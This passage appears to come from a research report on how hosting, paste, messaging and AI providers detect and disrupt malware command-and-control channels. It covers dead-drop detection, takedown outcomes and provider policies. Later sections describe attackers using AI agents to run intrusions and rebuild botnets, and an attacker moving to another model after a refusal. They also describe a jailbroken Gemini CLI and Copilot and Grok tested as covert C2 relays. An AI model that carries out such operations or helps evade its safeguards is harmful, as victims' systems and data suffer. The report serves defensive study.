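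Fuller, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a tool, VADER, to look for dead drop resolvers before anyone reported the abused content (*Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation*).

Attackers usually encode the C2 server's address in these posts and files, so a provider cannot find it by searching for known malicious addresses. Trying every possible decoding method on every post would take far too long, especially as attackers often apply several encodings in succession. But the implant has to decode the address, so it must contain the right decoding steps in the right order. VADER extracts these steps from a sample of the implant and turns them into a "recipe".

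The provider can then apply the recipe to other content on its service and check any resulting web or network addresses against lists of malicious ones. A match identifies a probable dead drop, even if its text looks nothing like the original. The researchers used this method to find three more WordPress pages from one sample of the Mudrop malware.

Fuller and colleagues analysed 100,000 Windows samples from 2012 to 2022 and found 8,906 that used dead drop resolvers. Seven recipes covered all of them. A provider could therefore search for a lot of malware with a few recipes, though it would need new ones when attackers changed their methods.

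The researchers did not have access to the services' stored content, so they tested the recipes on public recordings of network traffic. They found 72 more dead drops on 11 services, pointing to 67 C2 addresses. When they checked, 43 of the 67 (the paper gives 64.1%) were still online, meaning that a website or network connection was available at the address. This suggests but does not prove that the attackers were still using them.

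The better figure for removals is 68 of 72 dead drops (94.4%), from the conference paper by Yao and colleagues. Georgia Tech said in its earlier announcement of the work, in June 2025, that providers had removed 43 so far, but the paper uses 43 only for the number of servers still online. The announcement may give an earlier count or may have mixed up the two figures.

The researchers counted a dead drop as a false alarm if the provider left it online after receiving their report. By this measure, only four of the 72 were false alarms. But the measure depends on how providers responded as well as on VADER's accuracy. It would overcount false alarms if providers ignored correct reports, and undercount them if providers removed everything reported without checking.

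The method also still requires that someone has found at least one sample and that the hidden address is on a list of malicious addresses. In eight cases the attacker created the dead drop before the address was listed, so a search that day would have missed it.

An AI provider could run a similar search on messages and files stored in its customers' accounts, but SesameOp would be harder to find this way. Fuller and colleagues' results come almost entirely from content that attackers had encoded, and anyone who knows the encoding method can reverse it. SesameOp's operators encrypted their messages, so a provider would also need the decryption key.

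Providers cannot take down everything. About a quarter of the 8,906 samples found their servers through records on public blockchains, which nobody can delete. Defenders can still flag the records and block the servers they point to.

### Where attackers go afterwards

Attackers who lose an account or server often move to another, a pattern criminologists call displacement. Yao and colleagues found four malware families that had moved between services or between accounts on the same service. One moved from GitHub to Discord within about four months. The attackers changed their user names every time, but both families that switched services kept the same file name. The second provider could have searched for that name if the first had shared it.

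Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, followed three malware operations for a year after police and security companies acted against them in late 2015. They used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, and each operation responded differently:

- Dridex expanded during a 60-day campaign to redirect its traffic to servers under the defenders' control. It used servers in up to 35 countries, as well as services such as Dropbox.
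- Upatre's activity dropped sharply after arrests and seizures in Moscow. About five months later it moved from large email services to a file-hosting site and a set of automatically generated domains.
- Dorkbot's activity dipped briefly and then continued much as before. It had already been switching between servers before the takedown.

Ife and colleagues describe some of this as displacement and Dridex's growth as possible defiance, meaning that its operators did more in retaliation. They could not establish that the takedowns caused either response, partly because they had little information about which servers the police had targeted. A move that was already under way could also easily look like a reaction, as the Dorkbot case shows.

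*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence because it draws on work with the police and records of visits to the seized websites. The sites sold attacks that flood a target with traffic. Police seized 49 domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. More than half of the sites in the first group returned under new domains, in a median of one day, and all of those in the second group returned in a median of two days.

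The operators' new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first round of seizures also reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and the second round made little difference to the total number of attacks.

Faster removal may not discourage attackers from choosing a service. Nosyk and colleagues compared companies that sell domain names and found little association between how quickly they responded to abuse and how many phishing domains criminals registered with them. Strict registration rules were associated with 63% fewer malicious domains, while letting customers register domains or create accounts automatically through an API was associated with a 401% increase. Phishing is a special case because a site can collect passwords within hours. An implant needs its C2 channel for longer, so an early takedown should disrupt its operator more.

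*From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware advertised through YouTube videos, reports that attackers typically replaced or updated their hosted files within 48 hours. A provider that took three days to act on a report might find that the attacker had already changed the files.

Redirecting an implant that is already installed is harder. A person looking for a seized website can search for its new address, but an implant can use only the addresses and keys that it carries or has since received. Excluding samples that used blockchains, Fuller and colleagues found 6,706 that relied on dead drops, and only five had a backup. If a provider removes the dead drop before the implant has learned another address, the attacker may lose control of that machine, even if they have a new account ready for the next victims the same day.

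## How cloud, paste-site and messaging platforms responded

Cloud, paste-site and messaging companies have been finding implants on their services for more than fifteen years, and they have responded in different ways. Google has searched its own systems and closed every account it could tie to an attacker. Pastebin mostly waits for reports, and Discord changed its product to stop one common form of abuse. The responses differ partly because of what each company can see and partly because of how much it is willing to inconvenience its other users.

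### GitHub's line between research and attack

GitHub hosts some code that is deliberately dangerous. Researchers publish working attacks so that others can test their own systems, and professional security testers use open-source command-and-control (C2) software such as Havoc. A simple ban on malware would remove much of this legitimate code along with criminals' copies.

Until 2021, GitHub's acceptable use policy prohibited content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits" and gave command and control (C2) as an example of misuse. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Many people alleged that it had done so at the request of Microsoft, its parent company, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. GitHub replied that its policies did not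 allow demonstrations of flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

GitHub then asked for public comments on a new draft and adopted a revised version in June 2021. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), it concedes that people could read the earlier wording as hostile to "dual-use" projects, which serve both attackers and defenders. GitHub now explicitly permits these projects and assumes that people post them with good intentions. It forbids using the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as by managing C2 servers. It defines technical harms as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss.

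Under this rule, whether a file is acceptable depends on how someone uses it. A repository may hold the source code of a C2 program but may not deliver commands to implants. This distinction seems right, but it is harder to apply because a reviewer usually can't tell the two uses apart without a malware sample. That may be one reason GitHub took so long to handle the reports from Yao and colleagues, though they did not establish the cause.

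When criminals use a legitimate research project in a very widespread attack, GitHub may restrict the copy used in the attack, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It contacts the owner where possible, lifts the restriction when it can, offers an appeal, and deletes the material only as a last resort. The login requirement blocks implants that fetch the file anonymously while still letting researchers sign in and use it. An attacker could add login details to the implant, but GitHub would then have an account to trace.

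GitHub does not extend this tolerance to npm, its registry of JavaScript packages. It regards npm as mainly a place for installing and running code rather than for research. Installing a malicious npm package runs its code, whereas someone who opens a malicious file on GitHub may only want to read it.

The ban has not kept C2 off GitHub. In September 2025 the security company Darktrace described ShadowV2, a botnet whose control software ran on GitHub Codespaces (SiliconANGLE, *Darktrace reveals ShadowV2 botnet exploiting Docker misconfigurations in AWS*, 2025). Codespaces gives developers a working computer in the cloud, so GitHub was running the attacker's software as well as storing it. In its annual threat report, Cloudflare (2026) describes a group it calls PatheticSlug, which kept malware on Google Drive and Dropbox and used GitHub for C2.

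### Google's actions against C2 in Sheets and Calendar

The best-documented disruption of C2 on a cloud service took place in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes how Google cut off UNC2814, a group it has tracked since 2017 and suspects of links to the Chinese state. The group broke into telecommunications companies and government bodies. The operator put a command in one cell of a Google Sheets spreadsheet, and the group's implant, GRIDTIDE, carried it out and wrote the result back to the sheet.

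Google found the implant through its subsidiary Mandiant, which monitors customers' machines for signs of intrusion. An alert led Mandiant's analysts to the implant on one customer's server. Its settings held the login details for a Google account and the identifier of the spreadsheet, but they were encrypted, and the key was in a separate file on the infected machine. Someone who had only the implant, for example from VirusTotal, could not have read them. Google's published list of evidence includes both files.

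Google then terminated the attackers' cloud projects, disabled their accounts and revoked their access to the Sheets API. At about the same time, it worked with partners to disable the group's known servers and redirect its current and former domains to machines under the defenders' control. It also notified victims, offered help to those with confirmed intrusions, and published technical traces of the group's infrastructure dating back to at least 2023.

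The work outside Google's own services mattered because the attackers had another way in besides the spreadsheet. On the server that Mandiant examined, they had installed software that opened an encrypted connection to a machine of their own. That connection could have survived if Google had closed only the spreadsheet.

By 18 February Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 more countries. It does not explain how it identified them all. The spreadsheets probably helped, since each GRIDTIDE implant recorded its machine's name, user name and local network address in one when it started. While an outside researcher with one sample could have reported only one spreadsheet, Google could look across its own accounts, and it warned organisations that had never complained to it.

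The implant also used its spreadsheet in an unusual way. When it started, it cleared the first thousand rows, then checked the same cell for orders every second, slowing down after 120 attempts if none had arrived. People don't use spreadsheets like that, though legitimate programs sometimes do. Google owned the service and employed the investigators, but it still relied on evidence from an infected machine. It said an alert on a victim's server helped it understand the campaign faster.

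Google had dealt with a similar case in Calendar. *APT41 Uses Google Calendar for Command and Control* reports that Google's researchers discovered in late October 2024 that APT41, a Chinese state-linked group, was using a government website to deliver an implant named TOUGHPROGRESS. The operators wrote encrypted commands in the descriptions of calendar events, and the implant put its results in other events. Security Affairs' *China-linked APT41 used Google Calendar as C2 to control its TOUGHPROGRESS malware* quotes Google as saying it developed "custom fingerprints" to find and remove the attackers' calendars. Google also terminated their Workspace projects and added malicious addresses to Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous websites. SecurityWeek adds that Google gave affected organisations a sample of the implant's network traffic to help them look for it.

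Because the commands were encrypted, the fingerprints presumably matched some regular feature of the calendars or events. If so, a provider can search for other copies of a channel without being able to read the messages, once it has found the first example. This is encouraging for cases like SesameOp.

Google removed the attackers' accounts but did not change Calendar's functions, so others could use the same method. Glassworm's operators were still using Calendar event titles in May 2026. Cloudflare's threat report describes a group, FrumpyToad, that exchanged encrypted commands through event descriptions, although this may be the APT41 activity under another name.

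The longer-term effect of the Sheets action is also uncertain. Google carried out the disruption itself and published its February account only a week later. It expects UNC2814 to try hard to rebuild a campaign of this size but to have difficulty doing so. The group could easily move to another company's spreadsheets.

Google's record is weaker when reports come from outside the company. *From Cracks to Crooks* describes how YouTube acknowledged reports of videos that promoted malware but left the videos online for a long time. Attackers also put links in "community posts", text updates on a channel's page, which users had no way to report. This account rests on one researcher's experience, but it fits with Google's slow response to Yao and colleagues. Google seems to act much faster on a state espionage campaign that its own staff discovered than on a report from an outsider.

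### Microsoft, Dropbox and Amazon

Microsoft and Dropbox have acted much as Google has. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it had suspended more than 20 OneDrive applications created by a group it called POLONIUM, which had used OneDrive for C2. These applications are registered identities that let programs reach stored files, so suspending one is similar to disabling an API key. Microsoft also notified the affected organisations.

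When the security company FireEye discovered LOWBALL in 2015, Dropbox worked with it, and together they found signs of a second operation that FireEye had not known about. A provider can search for accounts that resemble the one an outsider's sample leads to, an advantage Google also had with GRIDTIDE.

Amazon rents out computing power and storage, so an attacker's C2 server may be a machine rented from Amazon. Amazon detects some attackers by running decoy machines that attract them and record their behavior. It said in 2023 that this system, MadPot, had identified nearly a thousand botnet C2 servers in one quarter, and that it had passed the details to the companies hosting them or selling their domain names. The method doesn't require reading customers' files, but it works best against botnets that attack machines at random, since an espionage group with a chosen target has no reason to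 touch a decoy.

None of these companies can do much about an attacker who moves to a competitor. Recorded Future reports that BlueBravo, an espionage group, switched its C2 from the note-taking service Notion to OneDrive and had earlier used Trello, Firebase and Dropbox. Recorded Future cites these changes as a sign of rapid innovation, and there is no evidence that takedowns forced them. But a group that has used five services is unlikely to give up when one of them closes its account.

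### Cloudflare and the position of an intermediary

Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors. It passes on requests, speeds up delivery and absorbs attacks, while another company usually stores the site. Cloudflare argues that this position limits what people should expect of it.

Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* distinguishes between its "pass-through" services and its newer hosting products. When Cloudflare hosts the content, it may remove active malware and anything used as part of a command-and-control (C2) system. This wording is almost the same as that of the rule GitHub abandoned in 2021. When Cloudflare only passes traffic through, it forwards complaints to the website's operator and hosting company, and gives the host the site's real network address so the host can find the material.

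In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, from around 2022, Cloudflare executives Prince and Starzak argue that the organisation closest to the content is best placed to judge it and can act most narrowly. If Cloudflare withdraws its protection, the content stays online with its host and becomes easier to attack. They compare Cloudflare to a phone company, which doesn't disconnect customers for saying hateful things.

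Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. Prince and Starzak write that authoritarian governments then made many more demands that it drop human rights organisations, often quoting Cloudflare's own justification. They concluded that the company should not hold the power to drop sites and should generally wait for a legal order.

Critics think the argument excuses Cloudflare too readily. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, contrasts Cloudflare with Amazon, which explicitly prohibits incitement to violence and has procedures for ending service. That dispute is about extremist speech. Command and control (C2) involves hardly any speech to protect, so the analogy with a telephone line is much weaker.

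Cloudflare puts a warning page in front of phishing and malware sites on all its services, including those where it hosts nothing, according to its *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025. This might also interrupt command and control (C2), because an implant expecting an order would receive a page that it probably can't use.

*From Cracks to Crooks* found that attackers who set up their own malware sites consistently used Cloudflare, partly because it hides the address of the server behind the site. A researcher who wants to complain to the host therefore depends on Cloudflare to forward the complaint. If the website's operator is the attacker, forwarding the complaint also warns them, although for some types of complaint the person reporting can ask Cloudflare not to tell the operator.

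The host may not help either. Some hosts sell "bulletproof" service, promising to ignore complaints and resist takedowns. *A Bulletproof Business* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026) found such promises in about 38% of the messages that its software classed as advertisements for criminal infrastructure on Telegram. The software made mistakes, and sellers can exaggerate. Still, complaining to "the organisation closest to the content" is unlikely to work when that organisation is paid to ignore complaints.

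The intermediary argument does not apply to content that Cloudflare hosts itself. Its Workers product runs customers' code, and its R2 product stores their files. Mamaril (2026), writing for the email security company Cofense, reports in *The Unintentional Enabler* that attackers were still using both for phishing and malware delivery in March 2026. In late 2025, Cloudflare's median response time to reports about hosted content was under an hour for automated responses, mostly to phishing, and 154 hours for the rest, including the time given to customers to respond.

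Even when it hosts content, Cloudflare tries not to punish the wrong customer. For example, Prince and Starzak write that if one of a shopping platform's millions of customers broke the rules, Cloudflare would not automatically cut off the whole platform.

### Pastebin and the researchers who searched it

Pastebin acted quickly on the reports from Yao and colleagues. But someone has to find a malicious post before reporting it, and for years outsiders did much of that work.

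Pastebin let researchers automatically search new posts for stolen data and malicious code through what it called a scraping API, which cost a one-time fee of $50. According to CyberScoop's *Pastebin just made it easier for hackers to avoid detection, researchers say*, the company announced in April 2020 that it had discontinued the service. Its terms had allowed researchers to collect public, non-personal information, but The Daily Swig found that Pastebin had since removed the references to scraping.

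Pastebin said it restricted scraping because third parties were abusing its API for commercial purposes. A researcher quoted in Vice's *Pastebin made it harder to scrape its site* replied that the company did not moderate its own content very well and had just lost "free crowd sourced content moderation". He expected attackers to use the site more as a result. According to The Daily Swig, Pastebin responded to critics by citing its own security team and saying it might offer researchers a new form of access.

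Later in 2020, Pastebin made outside searches even harder by adding password protection and a "burn after read" option, which deletes a post once someone has opened it. TechRadar's *Pastebin may have just doomed us all* explains that researchers had been using automated tools to find malicious posts soon after upload, add them to threat databases and report them for removal. The tools can't do this with posts they can't open. The article says only that Pastebin had "wanted to" end the scraping API in April, so it is unclear how completely researchers lost access.

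A post that deletes itself after one reading leaves nothing for an investigator to find, but it can serve only one infected machine. It might suit an attack on a chosen victim, but would be useless in a case like Zusy, where many machines have to read the same post. A password-protected post can serve any number of machines, but each implant has to carry the password, so an analyst who obtains a sample can open the post and show Pastebin what it contains.

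This makes the malware sample more important. Before the changes, a researcher could find an attacker's post by searching the site, perhaps before any victim had contacted it. Without search, the researcher has to wait for an infection and work back to the post, which accounted for most of the delay in the Zusy case.

Attackers kept using Pastebin after the policy changes. From October 2020 onwards, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed njRAT, a program for controlling computers remotely, downloading further malware from the site. This doesn't show whether the changes led to more abuse, because there is no comparable count from before them. According to Cloudflare's threat report, a group the company calls NastyShrew used two other paste sites, Teletype and Rentry, as dead drops in 2025.

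Some paste sites go further and prevent themselves from reading users' posts. pastebin.ca, a Canadian service unconnected with Pastebin, lets users encrypt posts in their browser before upload. According to pastebin.ca, the decryption key never reaches the company, and signed-in users can limit how many times others read a post.

The company still has some ways to act on abuse. pastebin.ca's *Privacy Policy* lists the information it may use, including patterns of access and the number of requests. A person who reports a post can also supply the decrypted text. This is useful for an encrypted service because someone who has analysed the malware can prove what a post contains, which the operator could not have known. The site's *Abuse and safety* page explains how police can make requests, including urgent ones without full legal process, and how users can appeal if the company removes something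 by mistake.

### Telegram, Discord and Slack

Messaging services suit command and control (C2) because they already carry messages both ways and let programs take part in conversations. In Recorded Future's data from 2021 and 2022, 30 malware families abused a messaging service, compared with 43 that abused cloud storage. Telegram accounted for two-thirds of the messaging cases and Discord for 28%. Most of the messaging cases involved infostealers, programs that collect passwords and send them out.

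On Telegram, malware usually communicates through a bot, an account that a program operates. The program has to present the bot's token, which works like an API key. An investigator who finds the token in a malware sample can tell Telegram which bot to disable. Identifying the person behind the bot is harder, and for years Telegram disclosed very little about its users.

Telegram used to promise in its privacy policy that it would give the authorities a user's IP address and phone number only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terrorism suspect. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024 as part of an investigation into crime on the service. The following month, Telegram widened the policy to cover suspects in other criminal cases that involve a breach of its terms. It still requires a valid order from a judicial authority and reviews each request.

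For C2, the change helps investigators after an attack more than it helps victims during one. It may lead police to an operator, but it does not require Telegram to look for malicious bots or remove them faster. Police would also learn little about an operator who registered with someone else's phone number and hid their network address.

Researchers have shown that Telegram could find many criminal channels by checking public ones. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) used a public catalogue to select 4,709 English-language Telegram channels with at least 10,000 followers, then examined each channel's description and latest ten posts. It identified 339 channels that shared criminal material, with a combined 23.8 million subscribers. Most offered pirated software, stolen login details or similar goods, and 42 specialised in malware and other hacking tools.

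The researchers then labelled posts by hand and used them to train a language model to recognise similar posts from their text. On 2,000 posts they checked afterwards, the model scored 97.8% on a measure that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. It did worst with pirated software, probably because a third of those posts contained a file but no text.

A small university team ran the model on live posts from Telegram and Facebook to find channels outside the original group, then reported its findings to Telegram and to the companies whose products or customers were affected. The reports led to the removal of 196 channels over about three months. Since a small team did this with public data, Telegram could presumably do the same on a larger scale.

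But the removals may have done little to disrupt the criminals. Saha Roy and colleagues also found that channel operators quickly moved to new channels and kept most of their subscribers. DarkGram works on public channels that advertise in plain words. It would not find private messages between an implant and a bot, which have no audience and may be meaningless to a reader.

The study by Ricaldi and colleagues suggests that removals might matter more where advertising is concentrated. They classified 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities on Telegram and found about 207,000 that advertised hosting, bulk email or other infrastructure. One community carried half of these, so closing it would remove many advertisements at once, although half of the ten busiest sellers also advertised elsewhere. The researchers had too few examples of C2 services to measure those separately. Their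 data runs from January 2023 to March 2025, across the change in Telegram's disclosure policy, so the totals can't show whether that change drove sellers away.

Links to files uploaded to Discord used to work for anyone, inside or outside the app, for as long as the file existed, so attackers used Discord to host malware for free. In late 2023, Discord announced that links used outside the app would expire after 24 hours. Links inside the app renew automatically, so ordinary users hardly notice the change.

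Discord's expiring links prevent an implant from downloading a file through an old link, even if Discord hasn't identified the file as malicious. This is an advantage over takedowns that require a sample first. Attackers can still infect people during a link's first day or obtain a new link. More importantly, the change affects only files downloaded to the victim's machine. Recorded Future found that 72% of the infostealers that abused legitimate services used them to send stolen data out. On Discord, they can do this through a webhook, an address that lets a program post messages in a channel, and expiring links don't affect webhooks.

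Slack sells mainly to organisations, each of which has its own workspace. In 2019 security researchers described SLUB, an espionage implant that read commands from GitHub and posted the results to a Slack workspace. Slack closed the workspace after the researchers reported it. That was enough to end the Slack part of the channel, because the attackers had created the workspace for the operation and no legitimate customer shared it. If the attackers had broken into a real company's workspace instead, Slack would have had to remove their access without disrupting the company's.

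### CARBONATO and Telegram in 2026

The CARBONATO botnet shows that attackers who have adopted AI still find Telegram useful. It looks for computers running Docker, which packages and runs other programs, with the control service left open to anyone. After breaking in, it installs an unmodified copy of Hermes Agent, the AI agent mentioned earlier, and announces the new machine to its operators on Telegram.

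The operators then type a task in Telegram. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) explains that the agent passes the task to a language model, which writes the commands to carry it out. The agent runs these commands on the infected machine and returns the results to the same conversation.

An attacker's messages to an AI agent are harder to recognise by their form than commands to older implants. Those implants expected a fixed format, which a provider could search for once it had a sample. An AI agent accepts ordinary language, and many legitimate users also control their agents from a messaging app. Telegram does not offer end-to-end encryption for conversations with bots, so in principle it can read the tasks an attacker sends through one. Some tasks would be incriminating, but a request to list the files on a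 server could also come from a legitimate administrator.

Disabling the bot would not free the machines, because CARBONATO also opens an encrypted connection from each one to a relay server in Costa Rica and reinstalls itself if someone removes its files. The Hacker News reports that the operators are probably based in Costa Rica too. ThreatDown dates the material in the operation's archive from October 2024 to August 2026, so at least some of the work continued long after Telegram widened its disclosure policy. The operators either did not fear a police request or thought the convenience outweighed the risk.

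The Hacker News reports that in July 2026 Palo Alto Networks linked a China-based attacker to a campaign in which Hermes Agent took instructions over Telegram and used a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets. Cloudflare's *Threat research* page lists another recent campaign that added Telegram as a command-and-control channel, but the listing does not mention an AI agent.

AI may also help attackers recover from takedowns. Trend Micro, a security company, obtained 200 session logs in which a Russian-speaking attacker used Google's Gemini CLI, an AI agent for programmers, to run a small botnet. The attacker had the agent move the command-and-control (C2) server to a new machine, and the instructions for the whole C2 operation fitted into three text files totalling about five kilobytes. Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but have less impact if attackers can rebuild faster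 than defenders respond.

### Which responses suit an AI service

| | Cloud and code hosts | Paste sites | Messaging services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | GitHub bans C2 but allows dual-use research; Cloudflare bans C2 on its hosting products | Pastebin removed its permission for research scraping in 2020 | Telegram's disclosure policy covers more crimes since 2024 |
| Reporting route | Varies widely; Cloudflare forwards complaints about sites it does not host | A form at Pastebin; pastebin.ca also accepts decrypted text as evidence | Reports about a channel, bot or workspace |
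| Proactive detection | Google's fingerprints for malicious calendars; Amazon's decoy machines | Pastebin cites its own security team; outsiders can search less than before | DarkGram shows that public criminal channels are easy to find; private bot traffic is harder |
| Design changes | GitHub can put a file behind a login; Cloudflare adds warning pages | Self-deleting and password-protected posts, which hinder outside researchers | Discord's file links expire after 24 hours outside the app |
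| Cooperation with police | Cloudflare follows valid legal orders on hosting and pass-through services, and joined a global operation against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA | pastebin.ca has a route for legal and emergency requests | Telegram may disclose a suspect's phone number and network address on a valid order |
| Evidence of effect | Google cut off a campaign with 53 confirmed victims; others continued to use Calendar | Pastebin removed all 13 items reported by Yao and colleagues; attackers still used the site after 2020 | 196 channels removed after DarkGram's reports; operators moved quickly to new ones |

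Google's actions against the Sheets and Calendar channels are the closest model for an AI provider whose storage is used as a relay. The provider can close the account, look for others that behave the same way and warn the organisations whose machines appear in the records. Making stored content expire would achieve little. SesameOp's implant deleted each order as soon as it had read it, so a 24-hour limit would not have hindered it.

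For a browsing relay, the design changes are more useful. GitHub's use of logins is a precedent for the login requirement Check Point recommends. The provider could also check each page against a list such as Safe Browsing before the assistant opens it, and return a warning instead of any listed page, much as Cloudflare does. This would not stop an attacker whose website nobody has reported, but it would add work to a method that appeals to attackers mainly because it takes little effort.

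When malware uses a model to decide what to do, the provider receives questions that a legitimate security tester might also ask. GitHub's current rule suits this problem better than its old one because it depends on whether someone is using the material in an attack. Applying such a rule takes evidence from outside the conversation. AI providers can't count on volunteers like those who used to search Pastebin, because customers' requests to a model are private. Providers therefore need a reporting route that accepts a malware sample and the API key inside it.

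If the key was stolen or belongs to a reseller, Cloudflare's treatment of the shopping platform is the better precedent. Cloudflare stopped the abusive use, told the customer, and left the rest of the account running. If the attacker and legitimate users share a single key, the provider would need the customer's help to block only the abusive use.

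## What AI providers have done when their services were abused

AI providers that find an attacker among their customers usually close the account, as cloud companies do. Microsoft has also changed how Copilot opens web pages and sued a group that resold stolen access to its AI service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also contacted organisations that attackers broke into using Claude. In most published cases, attackers had a model do much of their work, which leaves the provider a long record of requests. Providers have published far less about implants that contact an AI service from a victim's machine.

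### Accounts that providers found themselves

OpenAI disabled the SesameOp key after Microsoft reported the malware to it. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It then used what it learned to update Claude's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous activity.

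Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

| Attacker | What the AI did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns, watched the C2 channels for newly infected machines, and rebuilt implants that security products had detected | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
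| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran scripts, and copied data | Several large companies; one breach exposed the data of about 200 of the victim's own customers |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws, scouted government networks and assisted in break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted |
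| Russian-speaking criminals who had earlier attacked hotel-booking companies | Searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them, with several agents working in parallel | About 30 AI companies in four days |

The Russian espionage case comes closest to using a model to run command and control. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its implants, then altered and rebuilt the detected ones. The operator stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. But the implants depended on the attackers' own servers, so losing access to Claude would have deprived the group of the agents' work without disconnecting the infected machines.

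Closing accounts can be too slow to protect the first victims. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and another attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The affiliates used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, and a separate political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Cutting off a key after weeks can prevent further attacks, but by then the first victims have already lost their data. Anthropic says that all these keys came from its customers' systems and that the attackers did not break into its own.

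Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic holds the conversations. The Russian case has some independent support. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's account, Microsoft described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

Google takes similar steps with Gemini. Google (2026) reported in February that it had disabled accounts associated with malicious activity, and in May it listed classifiers and protections within the model alongside account closures. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini, so Google can in principle compare an attacker's requests with what investigators found on a victim's machine. Few other AI companies own a business that investigates intrusions.

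AI companies can use evidence that others publish to help identify who is abusing their services. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), part of a series of short case studies, describes Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned for trying to develop malware and command-and-control tools. Their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had reported. In another case, OpenAI linked accounts to known Chinese-aligned groups, and the email address used to register one account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI connected a third set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the account users had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

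These attackers were mostly building or improving their tools. OpenAI's 2026 reports cover other kinds of abuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, concentrates on scams and covert influence campaigns, and the June report covers two more influence campaigns. Neither adds a case of a model taking part in a live intrusion.

### Attacks that outsiders found

The public learned of the attacker who ran a botnet through Gemini CLI because researchers obtained the session logs. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from Trend Micro's research group, covers activity from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The attacker controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and gained access to its practice software's database. TrendAI calculates that the attacker wrote 11% of the text in the logs and Gemini wrote the rest.

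The attacker moved the botnet to a new server on 23 March because firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the old connections. TrendAI's title refers to the six minutes Gemini took to get the replacement running, but regaining control of the infected machines took longer. The work began at 12:42, and no machine had connected by 14:20. Gemini confirmed at 15:22 that all of them were back, two hours and 40 minutes after the start, including a break the attacker took. Most of the providers that Yao and colleagues measured took much longer than that to answer a report.

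Refusals sometimes limited what attackers could do with a model. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that Gemini refused to build a program that would spread itself through a network. When the attacker could not get past a refusal, they moved on to something else.

Google's Gemini model handled a month of this activity. Neither TrendAI nor Help Net Security reports any action by Google, so it is unclear whether Google noticed the account before the researchers did, or closed it. Closing the account would have made the botnet harder to run, but the attacker would still have controlled the infected machines, because they contacted a rented server and did not use Gemini.

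Cisco Talos has collected a larger set of logs. AI coding tools often keep a record of prompts on the user's computer, and attackers sometimes leave these records where researchers can obtain them. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines logs from attackers' machines that ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found people using AI to write malware, expand criminal operations and look for software flaws, sometimes to collect the rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

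Refusals often failed, whichever company's model the attacker used. In one case, a model refused to help someone run attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after the person had finished the tools. Beginners could produce working malware but struggled to improve it, whereas experienced attackers built sophisticated tools.

A log on the attacker's machine can contain evidence that no single provider has. Talos saw one person abandon a model that refused a task and finish it with another that had no such restrictions, so the first provider would have recorded a successful refusal.

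A failure rate calculated from these logs would be misleading. Talos could study only attackers who had left records, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Anthropic selected the most notable of the cases it had detected. Providers also have an interest in publishing their successes, and security vendors in showing that other defences fail.

### Changing a feature: Copilot and Grok

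Check Point's laboratory test, which used Copilot and Grok as browsing relays, gave Microsoft and xAI a chance to act before anyone had seen criminals use the method.

According to Check Point, Microsoft confirmed the finding and changed how Copilot fetches web pages after Check Point reported the problem privately. Check Point doesn't say when it made the report or how long Microsoft took. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026) adds that Microsoft did not specify what it had changed. Microsoft also advised organisations to use several layers of defence, because attackers may try to communicate through many kinds of service.

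Keeping the details private makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but it also prevents customers from judging how much protection they have gained. Discord, by contrast, told users exactly when its file links would expire, which made the measure's limits easy to see. Check Point Research had asked providers to require a login and tighten page fetching. The published description of Microsoft's change covers only page fetching, so Copilot may still accept anonymous visitors.

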